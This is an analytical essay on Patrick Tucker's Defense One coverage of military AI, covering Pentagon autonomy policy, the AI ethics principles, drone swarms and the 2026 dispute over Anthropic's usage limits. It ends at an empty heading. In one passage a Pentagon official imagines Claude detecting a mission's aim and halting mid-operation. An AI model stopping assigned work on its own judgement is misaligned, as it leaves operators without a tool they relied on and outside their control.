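# Patrick Tucker's reporting on military AI and autonomous weapons at Defense One

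## Tucker, Defense One and the argument of The Naked Future

Patrick Tucker is science and technology editor of Defense One, a US trade publication on defense and security. He wrote *The Naked Future* (2014), a popular book about what can be predicted from personal data. Before joining Defense One, he spent nine years as deputy editor of The Futurist, a magazine about long-range trends, according to Defense One's *Author Archive*. Since 2014 he has covered the AI programs of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025), autonomy in weapons, the rules for both, and the competition with China and Russia.

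The term "autonomous weapon system" comes up throughout that coverage. It means a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A drone that flies itself home while a pilot picks its targets doesn't qualify, but a munition that circles over an area and dives on whatever matches a stored radar signature does, because it selects the target itself.

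Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in 2012, updated it in 2023 and now plans to revise it. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some kinds of weapon before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike.

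The Pentagon began the Maven program in 2017 to find objects in imagery with AI, starting with drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018. The program has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform run by the software company Palantir.

From 2023 on, Tucker writes increasingly about large language models such as ChatGPT or Claude, which are AI systems trained on text to predict the next piece of text. An AI agent is software, usually built on such a model, that carries out multi-step tasks for a user.

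### A trade publication and its customers

Defense One started in 2013 with a newsroom of three, according to GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023). David Bradley's company, Atlantic Media, owned it at the time. In March 2020 a private equity firm, Growth Catalyst Partners, took a controlling stake in the division that published Defense One, and Bradley stayed on as an investor. GovExec's *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020) gives the terms. The division, now called GovExec, describes itself as a platform "for companies serving the public sector". Besides publishing news, it sells contractors data on what agencies are about to buy.

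About 77 percent of Defense One's audience in 2021 came from the executive branch, Congress and the military, according to GovExec's *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney Join* (2021). So Tucker writes for the people who buy, run and oversee the systems he reports on, and the companies that sell those systems pay to reach the same people. Some do so through articles that Defense One labels as sponsored, such as Raytheon's on its radar factory and L3Harris's on fuzes. In November 2018, while the argument over Maven was still recent, Defense One ran a sponsored piece by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton on AI for intelligence analysts.

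Defense One's program for the Tech Summit of June 16, 2026, listed Tucker on stage with the Pentagon's assistant secretary for science and technology, a NATO general, an admiral from the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, and the chief of naval research. Sessions marked "Underwriter", from SAP, Microsoft, Google and others, were scheduled between those interviews. The program names no Defense One reporter in the underwritten sessions, so it at least shows a separation between the newsroom and the sales department. Kevin Baron, the founding editor, told GovExec that the live events "serve one purpose: journalism." The page that quotes him ends by offering companies "brand elevation" in front of defense audiences.

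There is no sign that a sponsor has changed any of Tucker's stories. Access is a subtler pressure, since a reporter who wants the chief of naval research on stage again next year has some reason to stay on good terms with that office. But his recent articles at Defense One include several that no press officer would want. One reports that the Pentagon's update on its defense strategy "omits key threats". Another, on Russia's use of American-built AI, has a subheading that faults the Trump administration for not acting on the companies' warnings.

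### Reading a position out of reporting

To work out what a reporter thinks, a reader has to examine the parts of the reporter's articles separately and give them very different weight, because knowing who pays for the publication doesn't settle the question.

The best evidence of Tucker's own views is a sentence in which he draws a conclusion himself rather than attributing it to officials. Most of these sentences are in his analysis pieces, not his news reports, which relay events and what sources say. One analysis piece from autumn 2026 is headlined "The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new", and the "should" is not attributed to any source. Another headline, in the *Author Archive* of the sister site Washington Technology, is "The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots; it's worse human judgement". Editors often write headlines, so a headline is evidence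 of Tucker's view only as far as the text under it supports it.

His choice and framing of stories is weaker evidence, but still useful. When he reports on a White House technology strategy and the subheading points to "a glaring omission", that reflects someone's judgment about what the strategy should have included. But events determine much of what a reporter covers, and editors decide some of the rest. Ten years of returning to the same question therefore shows more about him than a single article on AI and biological weapons, which shows very little.

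The words of his sources take up most of the space in a news report, but they are the weakest evidence of Tucker's own views. He may well agree with the experts cited in "US has too few interceptors to deter war with China, experts say", but the article would read the same if he didn't, because a reporter's job is to report accurately what people said, including people he thinks are wrong. The officials and executives a defense reporter can reach also mostly favor the programs they run or sell, so counting quotations would make nearly every Pentagon reporter look like an enthusiast for military AI. Quotations are better evidence of Tucker's views when he endorses or answers them, or when one side of a dispute is missing from many of his articles.

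### The book's argument

The difficulty hardly arises in *The Naked Future*, where Tucker argues at length and in his own voice. He restated the book's argument twice in 2014, in a June talk transcribed as Carnegie Council's *The Naked Future* (2014) and in July on The Kojo Nnamdi Show, a Washington public radio program.

Tucker's argument begins with telemetry, the practice of taking measurements in one place and sending them to another in real time. His standard example is a hospital patient whose heart rate is sent to a nurse's station down the hall. He told The Kojo Nnamdi Show that the same thing now happens to healthy people all the time, at work and at home. A phone that is switched on exchanges signals with a cell tower, and the tower exchanges signals with its neighbors to determine which of them should carry the call. By his figures, each person passively produces about 1.8 million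 megabytes of data a year, of which only about a tenth is stored permanently, and the world would create 44 times as much digital information in 2020 as in 2009.

Tucker relies heavily on that last number to argue that there is no going back and that refusing to take part is futile. He also has a better reason, which is that other people's data can reveal information about those who refuse. Ronald Bailey describes the study behind this in Reason's *Welcome to the Naked Future*. Adam Sadilek, then at the University of Rochester, analyzed 26 million tweets from Los Angeles and New York to try to locate users who did not attach their position to their posts. If such a user had two real friends who did, the system could place that user within about 100 meters and 20 minutes, 47 percent of the time.

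Tucker then argues that people with a long enough data trail are predictable. Sadilek and John Krumm of Microsoft used data from GPS receivers carried by several hundred volunteers to build a model that forecast a person's location up to 80 weeks ahead with more than 80 percent accuracy. Tucker's explanation is that people guess at the future from the little they remember, whereas a machine with years of records can detect patterns too slow for anyone to notice. On the radio he went further, saying that "everything, with enough data, can actually be modeled."

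The evidence is more modest than that. Tucker said at the Carnegie Council that a guess based only on where someone lives and works is already right about half the time. Six years of tracking therefore raises accuracy from about 50 percent to 80 in predicting the most repetitive thing people do. His other favorite result concerns something less regular, the spread of flu. Sadilek's model used 4 million tweets by some 6,000 New Yorkers to predict 18 percent of the flu transmissions between them. Tucker calls this remarkable, and it may be, given the number of variables, but the model missed more than four in five transmissions.

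Unlike most writing on surveillance, *The Naked Future* urges people to claim their data and use the predictions made from it. "Your data is nothing less than a superpower waiting to be harnessed," Tucker writes. A forecast of a person's movements is a tool of control if only a government or a retailer holds it, but a convenience if that person holds it as well. He guesses that most people would use it to avoid someone they didn't want to meet. He also wants people to press for laws that protect them when they share their data. His model is the US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops health insurers from using a customer's genes against them. He would like the same protection for every kind of data a person generates.

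### Predicting a crime

Two of the book's eleven chapters deal with crime, one with "the where and the when" and the other with "predicting the who". At the Carnegie Council, Tucker gave an example about crime that, unusually, began with the victim.

Tucker said a person's chance of becoming the victim of a crime depends on circumstance, situation and environment, or who you are, what you are doing and where you are. A drug dealer at work in a bad part of town scores high on all three, a homemaker in church scores low, and a dealer in church or a homemaker selling drugs falls somewhere in between. He gave this ordering but no formula. These inputs used to be hard to collect, he argued, but a phone now supplies them minute by minute, so the score can rise and fall as a person walks across a city. Police departments have forecast where crime will happen for decades, he noted, citing New York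 under its commissioner William Bratton, and he wanted the person on the street to have the forecast too.

The same method becomes dangerous when police use it to pick out offenders. "At some point someone will be preemptively arrested," Tucker told the Carnegie Council, and he named China as the most likely place for a "nightmare scenario" in predictive policing. He also raised concerns about the United States, where he said police had used social network data in 2003 to anticipate a nonviolent protest against the World Trade Organization.

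A hypothetical example shows why switching from predicting victims to predicting offenders matters so much. Suppose that one person in a thousand will commit a violent crime this year, and that a model classifies both future offenders and everyone else correctly 80 percent of the time. In a city of 100,000, it would flag 80 of the 100 future offenders, but also 19,980 of the 99,900 other people. Only about one in 250 of the people flagged would be a future offender. With the same error rate, a tool that warned possible victims would only lead them to take a few unnecessary detours, but using it as grounds for arrest would be monstrous. Tucker's safeguard is political, since he said much of his hope was "predicated on the idea of living in a democracy", with governments that have to answer for what they do.

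### Doubts and replies

Thong Nguyen of the International Peace Institute reviewed the book for The Global Observatory in *New Book Looks Beyond Big Data Into a Naked Future*. Nguyen called its central claim, that the age of big data is giving way to a telemetric age, "bold—though not airtight". Nguyen doubts that the technology will ever be as complete and as deterministic as the book often makes it sound, and finds its use in policing the most troubling because punishment is far worse than embarrassment.

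Tucker partly answered this on the radio when he described what the new age is supposed to involve. He contrasted old-style big data, which meant asking moviegoers for their opinion outside the theater, with telemetry, which lets Netflix record where each viewer stops, skips and starts again. The example makes the distinction clear enough, but it doesn't show that the forecasts will become as good as the book's argument requires.

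Nguyen was also at the Carnegie Council and asked the first question, which was why individuals should come out ahead of governments and corporations that have more money and data. Tucker gave two reasons. The first was that the largest profits lie in selling to consumers, so companies will eventually sell people the use of their own data. He admitted that this was "somewhat of an article of faith". The second was that institutions can't keep control of the data they hold, as Edward Snowden's leak from the National Security Agency and the data breaches at the retailer Target showed. This second reason is weaker than it looks, because nobody got a usable forecast of their own life from Snowden's leak, and data stolen from a retailer goes to thieves rather than to its customers.

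Bailey liked the book better and judged that the benefits would greatly outweigh the drawbacks. But Reason's review complements Nguyen's question by objecting that Tucker calls for transparency and accountability from the police and other agencies without really exploring how to get them.

Another of Tucker's 2014 answers bears directly on weapons, although the discussion was not about them. Asked on The Kojo Nnamdi Show whether data-driven decisions would crowd out spontaneity, he replied that he had yet to find a technology that limited free will. People can always discard a machine's recommendations, he said, and will do so often and quickly if they are bad. That is much more plausible for movies and vitamin pills, where people soon notice a bad suggestion and it does little harm, than for an officer with a list of machine-generated targets and a few minutes to check them. The later headline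 about "worse human judgement" suggests that Tucker came to doubt it as well.

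## 2014 to 2025: ethics principles, drone swarms and the return of technology companies

Two months before that radio interview, Tucker had reported on military funding for robots that might make their own moral choices. *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals* (2014) described a five-year, $7.5 million grant from the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's science agency, to researchers at five universities. They aimed to give robots what the lead researcher, Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, called "moral competence" in Rensselaer's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong*. This is roughly the ability to learn, reason about and act on the laws and conventions that most people accept.

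Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, told Tucker that designers can program a suitable response to each situation they foresee, but the harder problem is a situation nobody foresaw, where the robot has to weigh the options itself. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thought machines could still behave more ethically than soldiers because they follow the rules of engagement to the letter. But that helps only where the rules already cover the situation, so it doesn't solve the problem Wallach described. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubted the whole effort because a robot with ethical rules installed "won't really care".

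Tucker covered both camps' views but got an important fact wrong. He wrote that the US military "prohibits lethal fully autonomous robots", but Directive 3000.09 contains no such ban. He also wrote that the directive offered "little reassurance", because the Pentagon could change it without asking Congress. He cited Heather Roff, then a scholar at the University of Denver, who called the lack of oversight "disconcerting". Five years later Roff was helping to write the Pentagon's AI principles, and Tucker had become much more hopeful about rules the Pentagon sets for itself.

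His other early report, *Inside the Navy's Secret Swarm Robot Experiment* (2014), has more engineering detail. It describes 13 unmanned boats escorting a ship on the James River in Virginia. The boats detected a suspicious vessel with radar and infrared sensors, shared their data, planned their own routes and surrounded it. One person supervised a maneuver that used to take 40 people. The control unit came from NASA's work on a Mars rover, and the Navy could fit it to boats it already owned. If a boat lost contact, it stopped.

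Tucker wrote that the boats showed behaviors people associate with a prefrontal cortex, which overstates what was route planning. He also saw the test as the clearest sign yet of human presence "retreating ever deeper into the background" as armed systems became more automated. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the autonomous boats could not fire a weapon on their own, so they were not autonomous weapons. Tucker mentioned a machine gun among their equipment but not this limit.

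### Google's protest and the Pentagon's principles

Google had not been open with its staff about its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and in 2018 employees protested and some resigned. The company decided not to renew the contract and adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Tucker later wrote that the episode "catalyzed" the Pentagon's own AI ethics principles.

In July 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to draft ethics principles for military AI. Over 15 months the board consulted more than 100 experts, read almost 200 pages of public comments and tested its ideas in a classified exercise. Its *AI Principles*, published in October 2019, called for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

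Tucker responded that week with *The Pentagon's AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good*. He wrote that the Pentagon had "leapfrogged Silicon Valley", at least in its guidelines, and could lead in setting standards if it managed to adopt and follow those guidelines.

### What the principles ask of engineers

"Responsible" means that people exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for what the system does. In its longer supporting document for *AI Principles*, the board divided that responsibility among the people who design, buy and test a system, the commanders who use it, and the state, which must answer for unlawful acts afterwards. Engineers would have to give operators enough information about the system's behavior to make an informed choice. They might also have to build in limits modeled on those of the stock market, where trading stops when prices cross a set threshold.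 A military equivalent could be a cap on how much force a system may use, or a requirement for new authorization at each stage of an operation.

The "equitable" principle is about unintended bias. Engineers would check whether their training data could lead a model to treat people unfairly, as happened with an Amazon hiring tool that favored men after being trained on ten years of mostly male applications. The board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage in combat. The board also wanted targeting systems to be biased toward enemy combatants and away from civilians. In a footnote on personnel software, it cited one of Tucker's own articles, about the military's monitoring of employees.

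Tucker wrote that "traceable" meant technicians must be able to see how the software reached any output. The board asked only that technical experts have "an appropriate understanding" of the system and that its methods, data sources and documentation be auditable. In practice, engineers would record where each dataset came from and what it is suitable for, log who uses the system and why, and keep testing it on hypothetical cases to catch changes in its behavior. Roff told Tucker that auditors should also check whether anyone was reusing a model for another purpose. These records are useful, but an engineer could have all of them and still not know why a neural network labeled a particular truck as a missile launcher.

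A "reliable" system has a defined domain of use and passes tests within it throughout its life. A model that finds vehicles in desert imagery would need new tests before anyone used it over a forest. Systems that keep learning after deployment are the hardest cases, because they are no longer the same systems that passed the tests. The board also admitted that testing every interaction between several AI systems "may in fact be impossible". Tucker considered reliability the Pentagon's biggest challenge. Roff told him that old testing methods would not work for these tools, and that the wish to field them quickly would get in the way.

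A "governable" system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and either a person or the software itself can disengage it when it misbehaves. Roff called this a "failsafe" and spoke of "graceful degradation", meaning that when one layer of a system fails, the rest loses some function but keeps working. The board wanted high-risk systems to detect when they had left their domain of use and then halt or request guidance from an operator. But it did not demand that operators be able to disable every AI system completely. The board explained in a footnote that the Pentagon already has weapons that nobody can recall after a certain point, and that a stricter requirement for AI "could constrain the Department".

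### Better placed than Google?

Tucker gave several reasons to expect more from the Pentagon's list than from Google's. He wrote that corporate principles read "more like marketing statements" and help companies keep doing what they had already decided to do. Google's principles were 882 words long, shorter than his article, and the company had dissolved its AI ethics board within a week of convening it. The Pentagon was only beginning to adopt AI, so it had no practices to protect with loopholes. It also had a new office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose job included building such standards into the way the military develops and buys AI.

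The last of these is the best reason, because a customer can write a principle into a contract and refuse software that doesn't meet it. The Pentagon did some of this in 2021, when its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, issued guidelines for contractors. Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* described them as a step-by-step framework. *Ethics for an Automated Army* gives a case in which the guidelines helped. A team realized that its system for reading x-rays could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions, and it tested the model on such images.

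The claim of a fresh start is less convincing, because the board chose a definition of AI to fit what the Pentagon had been building for 40 years, and Maven was already two years old. Tucker also quoted Ben Wagner, a researcher on internet and human rights, who said the trouble with corporate principles was that they were voluntary. The Pentagon's are voluntary too, in the sense that the Pentagon applies them to itself. Tucker acknowledged this, writing that leaders might come to feel constrained and that "neither China nor Russia have anything similar." In 2014 the directive had failed to reassure him because of much the same weakness, but now he mostly hoped for the best.

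He ended by predicting that if the Pentagon did use AI dangerously, it would be because it had ignored good guidelines rather than lacked them.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told the Associated Press for *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) that she worried the guidelines were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because the word "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. In the version of the story that PBS carried, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, defended the broad wording, arguing that specific restrictions could go out of date and hamper soldiers. American diplomats had defended the word "appropriate" in 2016, saying that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon, the mission and how close civilians are.

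Shanahan and the diplomats are right that no single standard would suit both a missile interceptor and a strike on an apartment building. But flexible wording works only if someone sets a minimum level of human judgment for each kind of weapon. Otherwise an officer who approves machine-generated targets every ten seconds can say that ten seconds was appropriate. Tucker's prediction leaves out the possibility that the Pentagon could follow its guidelines and still use AI dangerously. His prediction is more convincing on traceability and reliability, where people can check whether the records and test results exist.

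In CSIS's *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, Morgan Dwyer liked the principles but pointed to another gap. The same board had earlier urged the Pentagon to treat speed as a measure to maximize in software development. Careful documentation and testing take time, and the board had not settled which should take priority. The pressure for speed was strong. The fiscal 2021 budget request included $800 million for accelerated work at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and for Maven, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*.

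Tucker gave critics more space when he broke the news of the coming adoption on February 18, 2020, in *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI*. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, wanted the Pentagon to publish standards for holding individuals accountable when AI weapons cause accidents. Frank Sauer, who works on arms control for robots, praised the board's document but feared uncontrollable escalation once machines handled every step from finding a target to killing it.

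Defense Secretary Mark Esper had the Pentagon adopt the principles six days later. GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the final list "just about identical" to the draft, though a few changes loosened it. The Pentagon would "minimize" unintended bias where the board had written "avoid", and the final text on shutting systems down, which Ethical Psychology reproduces, no longer mentions escalation. Georgetown University researchers later judged, in CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, that the principles had shaped the Pentagon's thinking but were "not quite sufficient" to guide AI from development to operations.

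### Chinese drones for the Middle East

Tucker had already warned of rival countries' robots in *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (2015), where he reported the deputy defense secretary's statement that Russia was preparing for all-robot fighting units. The week after his article on the ethics draft, he published a more specific story, *SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast* (2019).

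Esper made the claim in a speech to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He said that China was already exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East. He added that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. In the words Tucker quoted, Esper did not say where the drones advertised as autonomous were going. Tucker combined the two statements in his opening sentence and kept the word "advertised", but in the next sentence he wrote that Esper had "acknowledged" sales of drones able to kill with little or no human oversight, as if that were an established fact.

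Tucker's example was the Chinese company Ziyan's Blowfish A3, a small helicopter drone with a machine gun. The evidence of its autonomy was Ziyan's marketing, in which the company said the drone "autonomously performs" complex missions such as reconnaissance and "targeted precision strikes". That could equally describe a drone that selects its own targets or one that flies itself to a place an operator has chosen and fires at what the operator has picked out. Tucker cited no test, combat record or independent inspection that would show which it was.

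The evidence of exports was thin as well. Greg Allen, then at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had written that Ziyan was negotiating to sell an earlier model, the A2, to Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Only Saudi Arabia is in the Middle East, and negotiations don't prove that any drones were delivered. So the story showed much less than its headline claimed: a Chinese company was offering an armed drone as autonomous, and the US defense secretary was worried about it. Others went further than Tucker. FlightGlobal dropped "advertised" and reported that the exported drones "are capable of launching autonomous attacks".

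Tucker also left out a reason for China's success as a seller. Breaking Defense (2019) noted in its report on the speech that the United States had helped create the demand China was meeting by being very cautious about exporting advanced drones.

### Software for Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a large drone program. Speakers at an event hosted by Brookings (2025) recalled that it was meant to field, within two years, large numbers of autonomous drones cheap enough to lose. The aim was to deter China from military action in the Pacific.

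In *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024), Tucker reported that the Defense Innovation Unit had chosen Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototype software that would coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of drones in the air, on land and at sea. Other companies would work on keeping the drones in contact while an enemy jammed their signals. An official explained that the Pentagon was buying the software separately from the drones, so it needed open designs that would work with many kinds of hardware.

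This was the problem the Navy had worked on in 2014, but on a much larger scale. The savings depend on one person directing many drones, because otherwise a thousand drones would need a thousand pilots. Tucker reported Anduril's claim that a single soldier in an Army test had managed a team of drones that found, identified and destroyed an air-defense missile site. He didn't report how much the soldier had decided and how much the software had, which determines whether the drones amounted to an autonomous weapon.

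Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, came closer to answering that question. He said he would want a ship's defenses on "full auto" against incoming ballistic missiles, but would handle a complex attack "very circumspectly, because you're taking lives." His distinction supplies some of the meaning that Suchman found missing from "appropriate levels of judgment," though it is only one commander's view. Paparo also cited Ukraine's sinking of a Russian cruiser as a lesson in denying the sea to an enemy cheaply. Tucker added in brackets that a sea drone had sunk it, but the ship, the *Moskva*, sank in 2022 after missiles fired from the shore hit it.

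By August 2025, Replicator had produced "hundreds" of systems, well short of its goal of thousands, according to a Congressional Research Service finding that Responsible Statecraft cited. The Pentagon then essentially renamed it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Defense One (2026) reported. Commanders still could not spare a soldier for every drone, which was the larger problem.

### Google comes back

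In February 2025 Google dropped its ban on using AI in weapons. Tucker's analysis, *What Google's return to defense AI means* (2025), had a subheading about "the plain fact that only the Pentagon will set boundaries". Tucker himself went further in the text, writing that the decision underscored how the Pentagon, "not any single company", must be the main regulator of the military's AI.

Google's reversal shows that a company may abandon a promise when its market changes, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon, which buys and uses the technology, should be the regulator. Congress could write limits into law, and governments could agree on them by treaty. Tucker discussed neither option, although Congress's absence had been part of his complaint in 2014. He said it was an open question whether the new administration would change the AI ethics principles.

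His choice of sources also favored Google's move. An anonymous person familiar with the company's thinking called it a "long-overdue correction". Greg Allen, by then at the think tank CSIS, called it "fabulous", and the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich said the original ban had probably been too zealous. Tucker covered the opponents, who included some Google employees and human-rights groups, in one sentence and quoted none of them. He ended with the head of a health-app company, who said China was ahead because it had not insisted on human supervision.

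He was right, though, that the industry had changed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI firms had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in one fiscal year. Fortune (2026) reported that employees had also lost much of the leverage they had in 2018, because layoffs across the industry made it harder to organize.

### Computing power and China

Two weeks before the article on Google, Tucker covered another alliance between Washington and technology companies. *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025) was about Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and foreign investors to build data centers in the United States. The partners began with $100 billion and hoped to reach $500 billion within five years. By comparison, China had announced a $6.1 billion program for eight computing hubs the previous August.

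Tucker himself concluded that the AI race with China was beginning to depend on "sheer computing power instead of clever programming". Two of his sources agreed. Ylli Bajraktari, who heads a think tank on technology competition, said the main American bottleneck was infrastructure, including electricity, and Allen saw the contest moving from software secrets to large-scale hardware. Tucker also reported Elon Musk's claim that the partners didn't have the money. Tucker made China's timetable look longer than it was by writing that its 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2050. The Defense Innovation Board had given the date as 2030.

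That same week, a new model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek cast doubt on this conclusion. DeepSeek said the model beat OpenAI's most sophisticated one on several tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning (Fortune, 2025). It developed the model despite American export controls meant to slow China's access to advanced chips. Data centers are still useful, because the gains from computing power and better programming multiply each other. A laboratory that halves the computation a model needs gets twice as much from the chips it already has, so better programming in China could offset some of the American advantage in hardware.

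## Early 2026: the new AI strategy, the dispute with Anthropic and human judgement

In February 2025 Tucker wrote that it was an open question whether the new administration would change the AI ethics principles. He partly answered it eleven months later in *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The article covered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcements of a new strategy for adopting AI faster, the Pentagon's third in four years, and of plans to offer Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on military networks, including classified ones.

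The strategy is a six-page Department of War (2026) memorandum in which Hegseth orders the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. Three of its seven lead projects concern combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to test new ways of fighting with AI, Agent Network develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two more projects concern intelligence. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant aims to replace fixed deterrent postures with pressure that changes with events. GenAI.mil gives the Pentagon's three million personnel access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents is for developing ways to build agents for office work. Each project has a single leader and had six months to show a first result.

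Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and he counted testing and certification rules among the possible barriers. Morgan Dwyer of CSIS had pointed out that the Pentagon had not decided whether speed or careful testing should come first. Hegseth chose speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend.

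The memorandum never mentions the ethics principles. Its one passage on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'", which he associates with diversity programs, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. He gives officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services.

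Tucker inferred that AI would now have to meet only the legal standard that applies to all military force, rather than a higher one requiring "meaningful human control". Since the strategy doesn't expressly drop the higher standard, he expected confusion, with some commanders interpreting it their own way and others ignoring it. He wrote that the "conspicuously absent" ethics principles existed to settle this kind of discrepancy.

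The inference goes too far. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser phrase than Tucker's, and a contract clause that stops a supplier from forbidding a use doesn't cancel the Pentagon's own rules on that use. Tucker also wrote that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethics as "blockers", but Hegseth's list of blockers covers things like data sharing, testing, contracting and hiring. Still, Tucker had good reason to worry. Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum, and that policy includes the ethics principles. The principles also rest on a defense secretary's memorandum, not a statute, so the new board could apparently waive them.

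Tucker makes some of the article's sharpest criticisms in his own voice. He described Grok as known for its "partisan, even Nazi, slant" and wrote that European allies were turning away from American technology companies because of the administration's "aggression toward democracies". He added that a growing number of lawmakers doubted the administration's ability to understand or follow the law. That doubt matters to his argument because how far "any lawful use" restrains the military depends on the officials who decide what is lawful.

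### The principles on paper and in practice

A month later, in *The Pentagon says it's getting its AI providers on 'the same baseline'* (2026), Tucker reported that Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the military still followed its ethics principles. Michael said the Pentagon is hierarchical, so when a secretary has approved policies, "people follow them. So that's not an issue."

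Michael was speaking to venture capital investors at an Amazon event and vouching for his own organization. The Pentagon's AI office had reported to him since August 2025, and Hegseth had put him in charge of setting up the board that waives requirements. Tucker attributed the assurance to Michael in both the subheading and the text, and noted that the new strategy "questions the very meaning" of responsible AI.

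The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later reviewed the Pentagon's work on the principles. By February 2026, the month Michael spoke, the division that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. Of the 64 tasks the Pentagon set itself in 2022 to put the principles into practice, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. A council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

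Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence*. Three people could not examine all of those. The military services do much of the work themselves, but their record is mixed too. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, and four said their project had no requirements that matched the responsible AI policy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output.

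So Michael was right that the principles remained in force, and Tucker's headline was wrong if it meant that Hegseth had repealed them. But a rule requiring that auditors be able to trace a system's data does little if there are hardly any auditors. Tucker predicted in 2019 that any dangerous use of AI would come from ignoring good guidelines, and GAO's findings suggest how that could happen without anyone deciding to ignore them.

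### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, as did OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael admitted that the contracts lacked "a lot of specificity". According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the Pentagon then asked all four companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

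Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. Amodei refused on February 26, and Tucker covered the refusal in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026).

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the claim that the military wanted autonomous weapons or mass surveillance was a false narrative "peddled by leftists in the media." He said the military only wanted to use the model for lawful purposes. Michael argued that the model might be unreliable, and imagined troops using Claude during a mission when "the model itself learns what you're trying to do… and it stops working." An official told Axios that the two exceptions had too much gray area, and that the Pentagon could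 not negotiate with a supplier over individual uses.

Amodei replied that in "a narrow set of cases" AI can undermine democratic values, and that some uses are beyond what current technology can do safely and reliably. According to Tucker's sources, Anthropic executives said they could not guarantee that Claude would perform safely in lethal autonomous operations without meaningful human supervision, and that its unpredictability was a reason to have limits.

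Michael's scenario was hypothetical, and the contract language he wanted would not prevent it. A clause can stop a company from prohibiting a use, but it doesn't change how the company has trained the model to respond. The Pentagon would still have to test the model on the mission and keep a backup. Michael's better argument was that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how armed forces operate. But that principle doesn't oblige a company to sell, and the Pentagon threatened to do much more than switch suppliers.

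Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defense. Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. They don't quite contradict each other, since a military can fear a company's control over a product because it depends on that product. But forcing an unwilling company to supply software would hardly make the software more trustworthy.

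Tucker gave the two sides similar space, under the subheading "Breaking up for the wrong reasons". He closed with Senator Mark Warner's call for binding laws and the observation that Congress had never legislated limits on autonomous weapons. His article on Google a year earlier did not mention Congress.

### Replacing Claude

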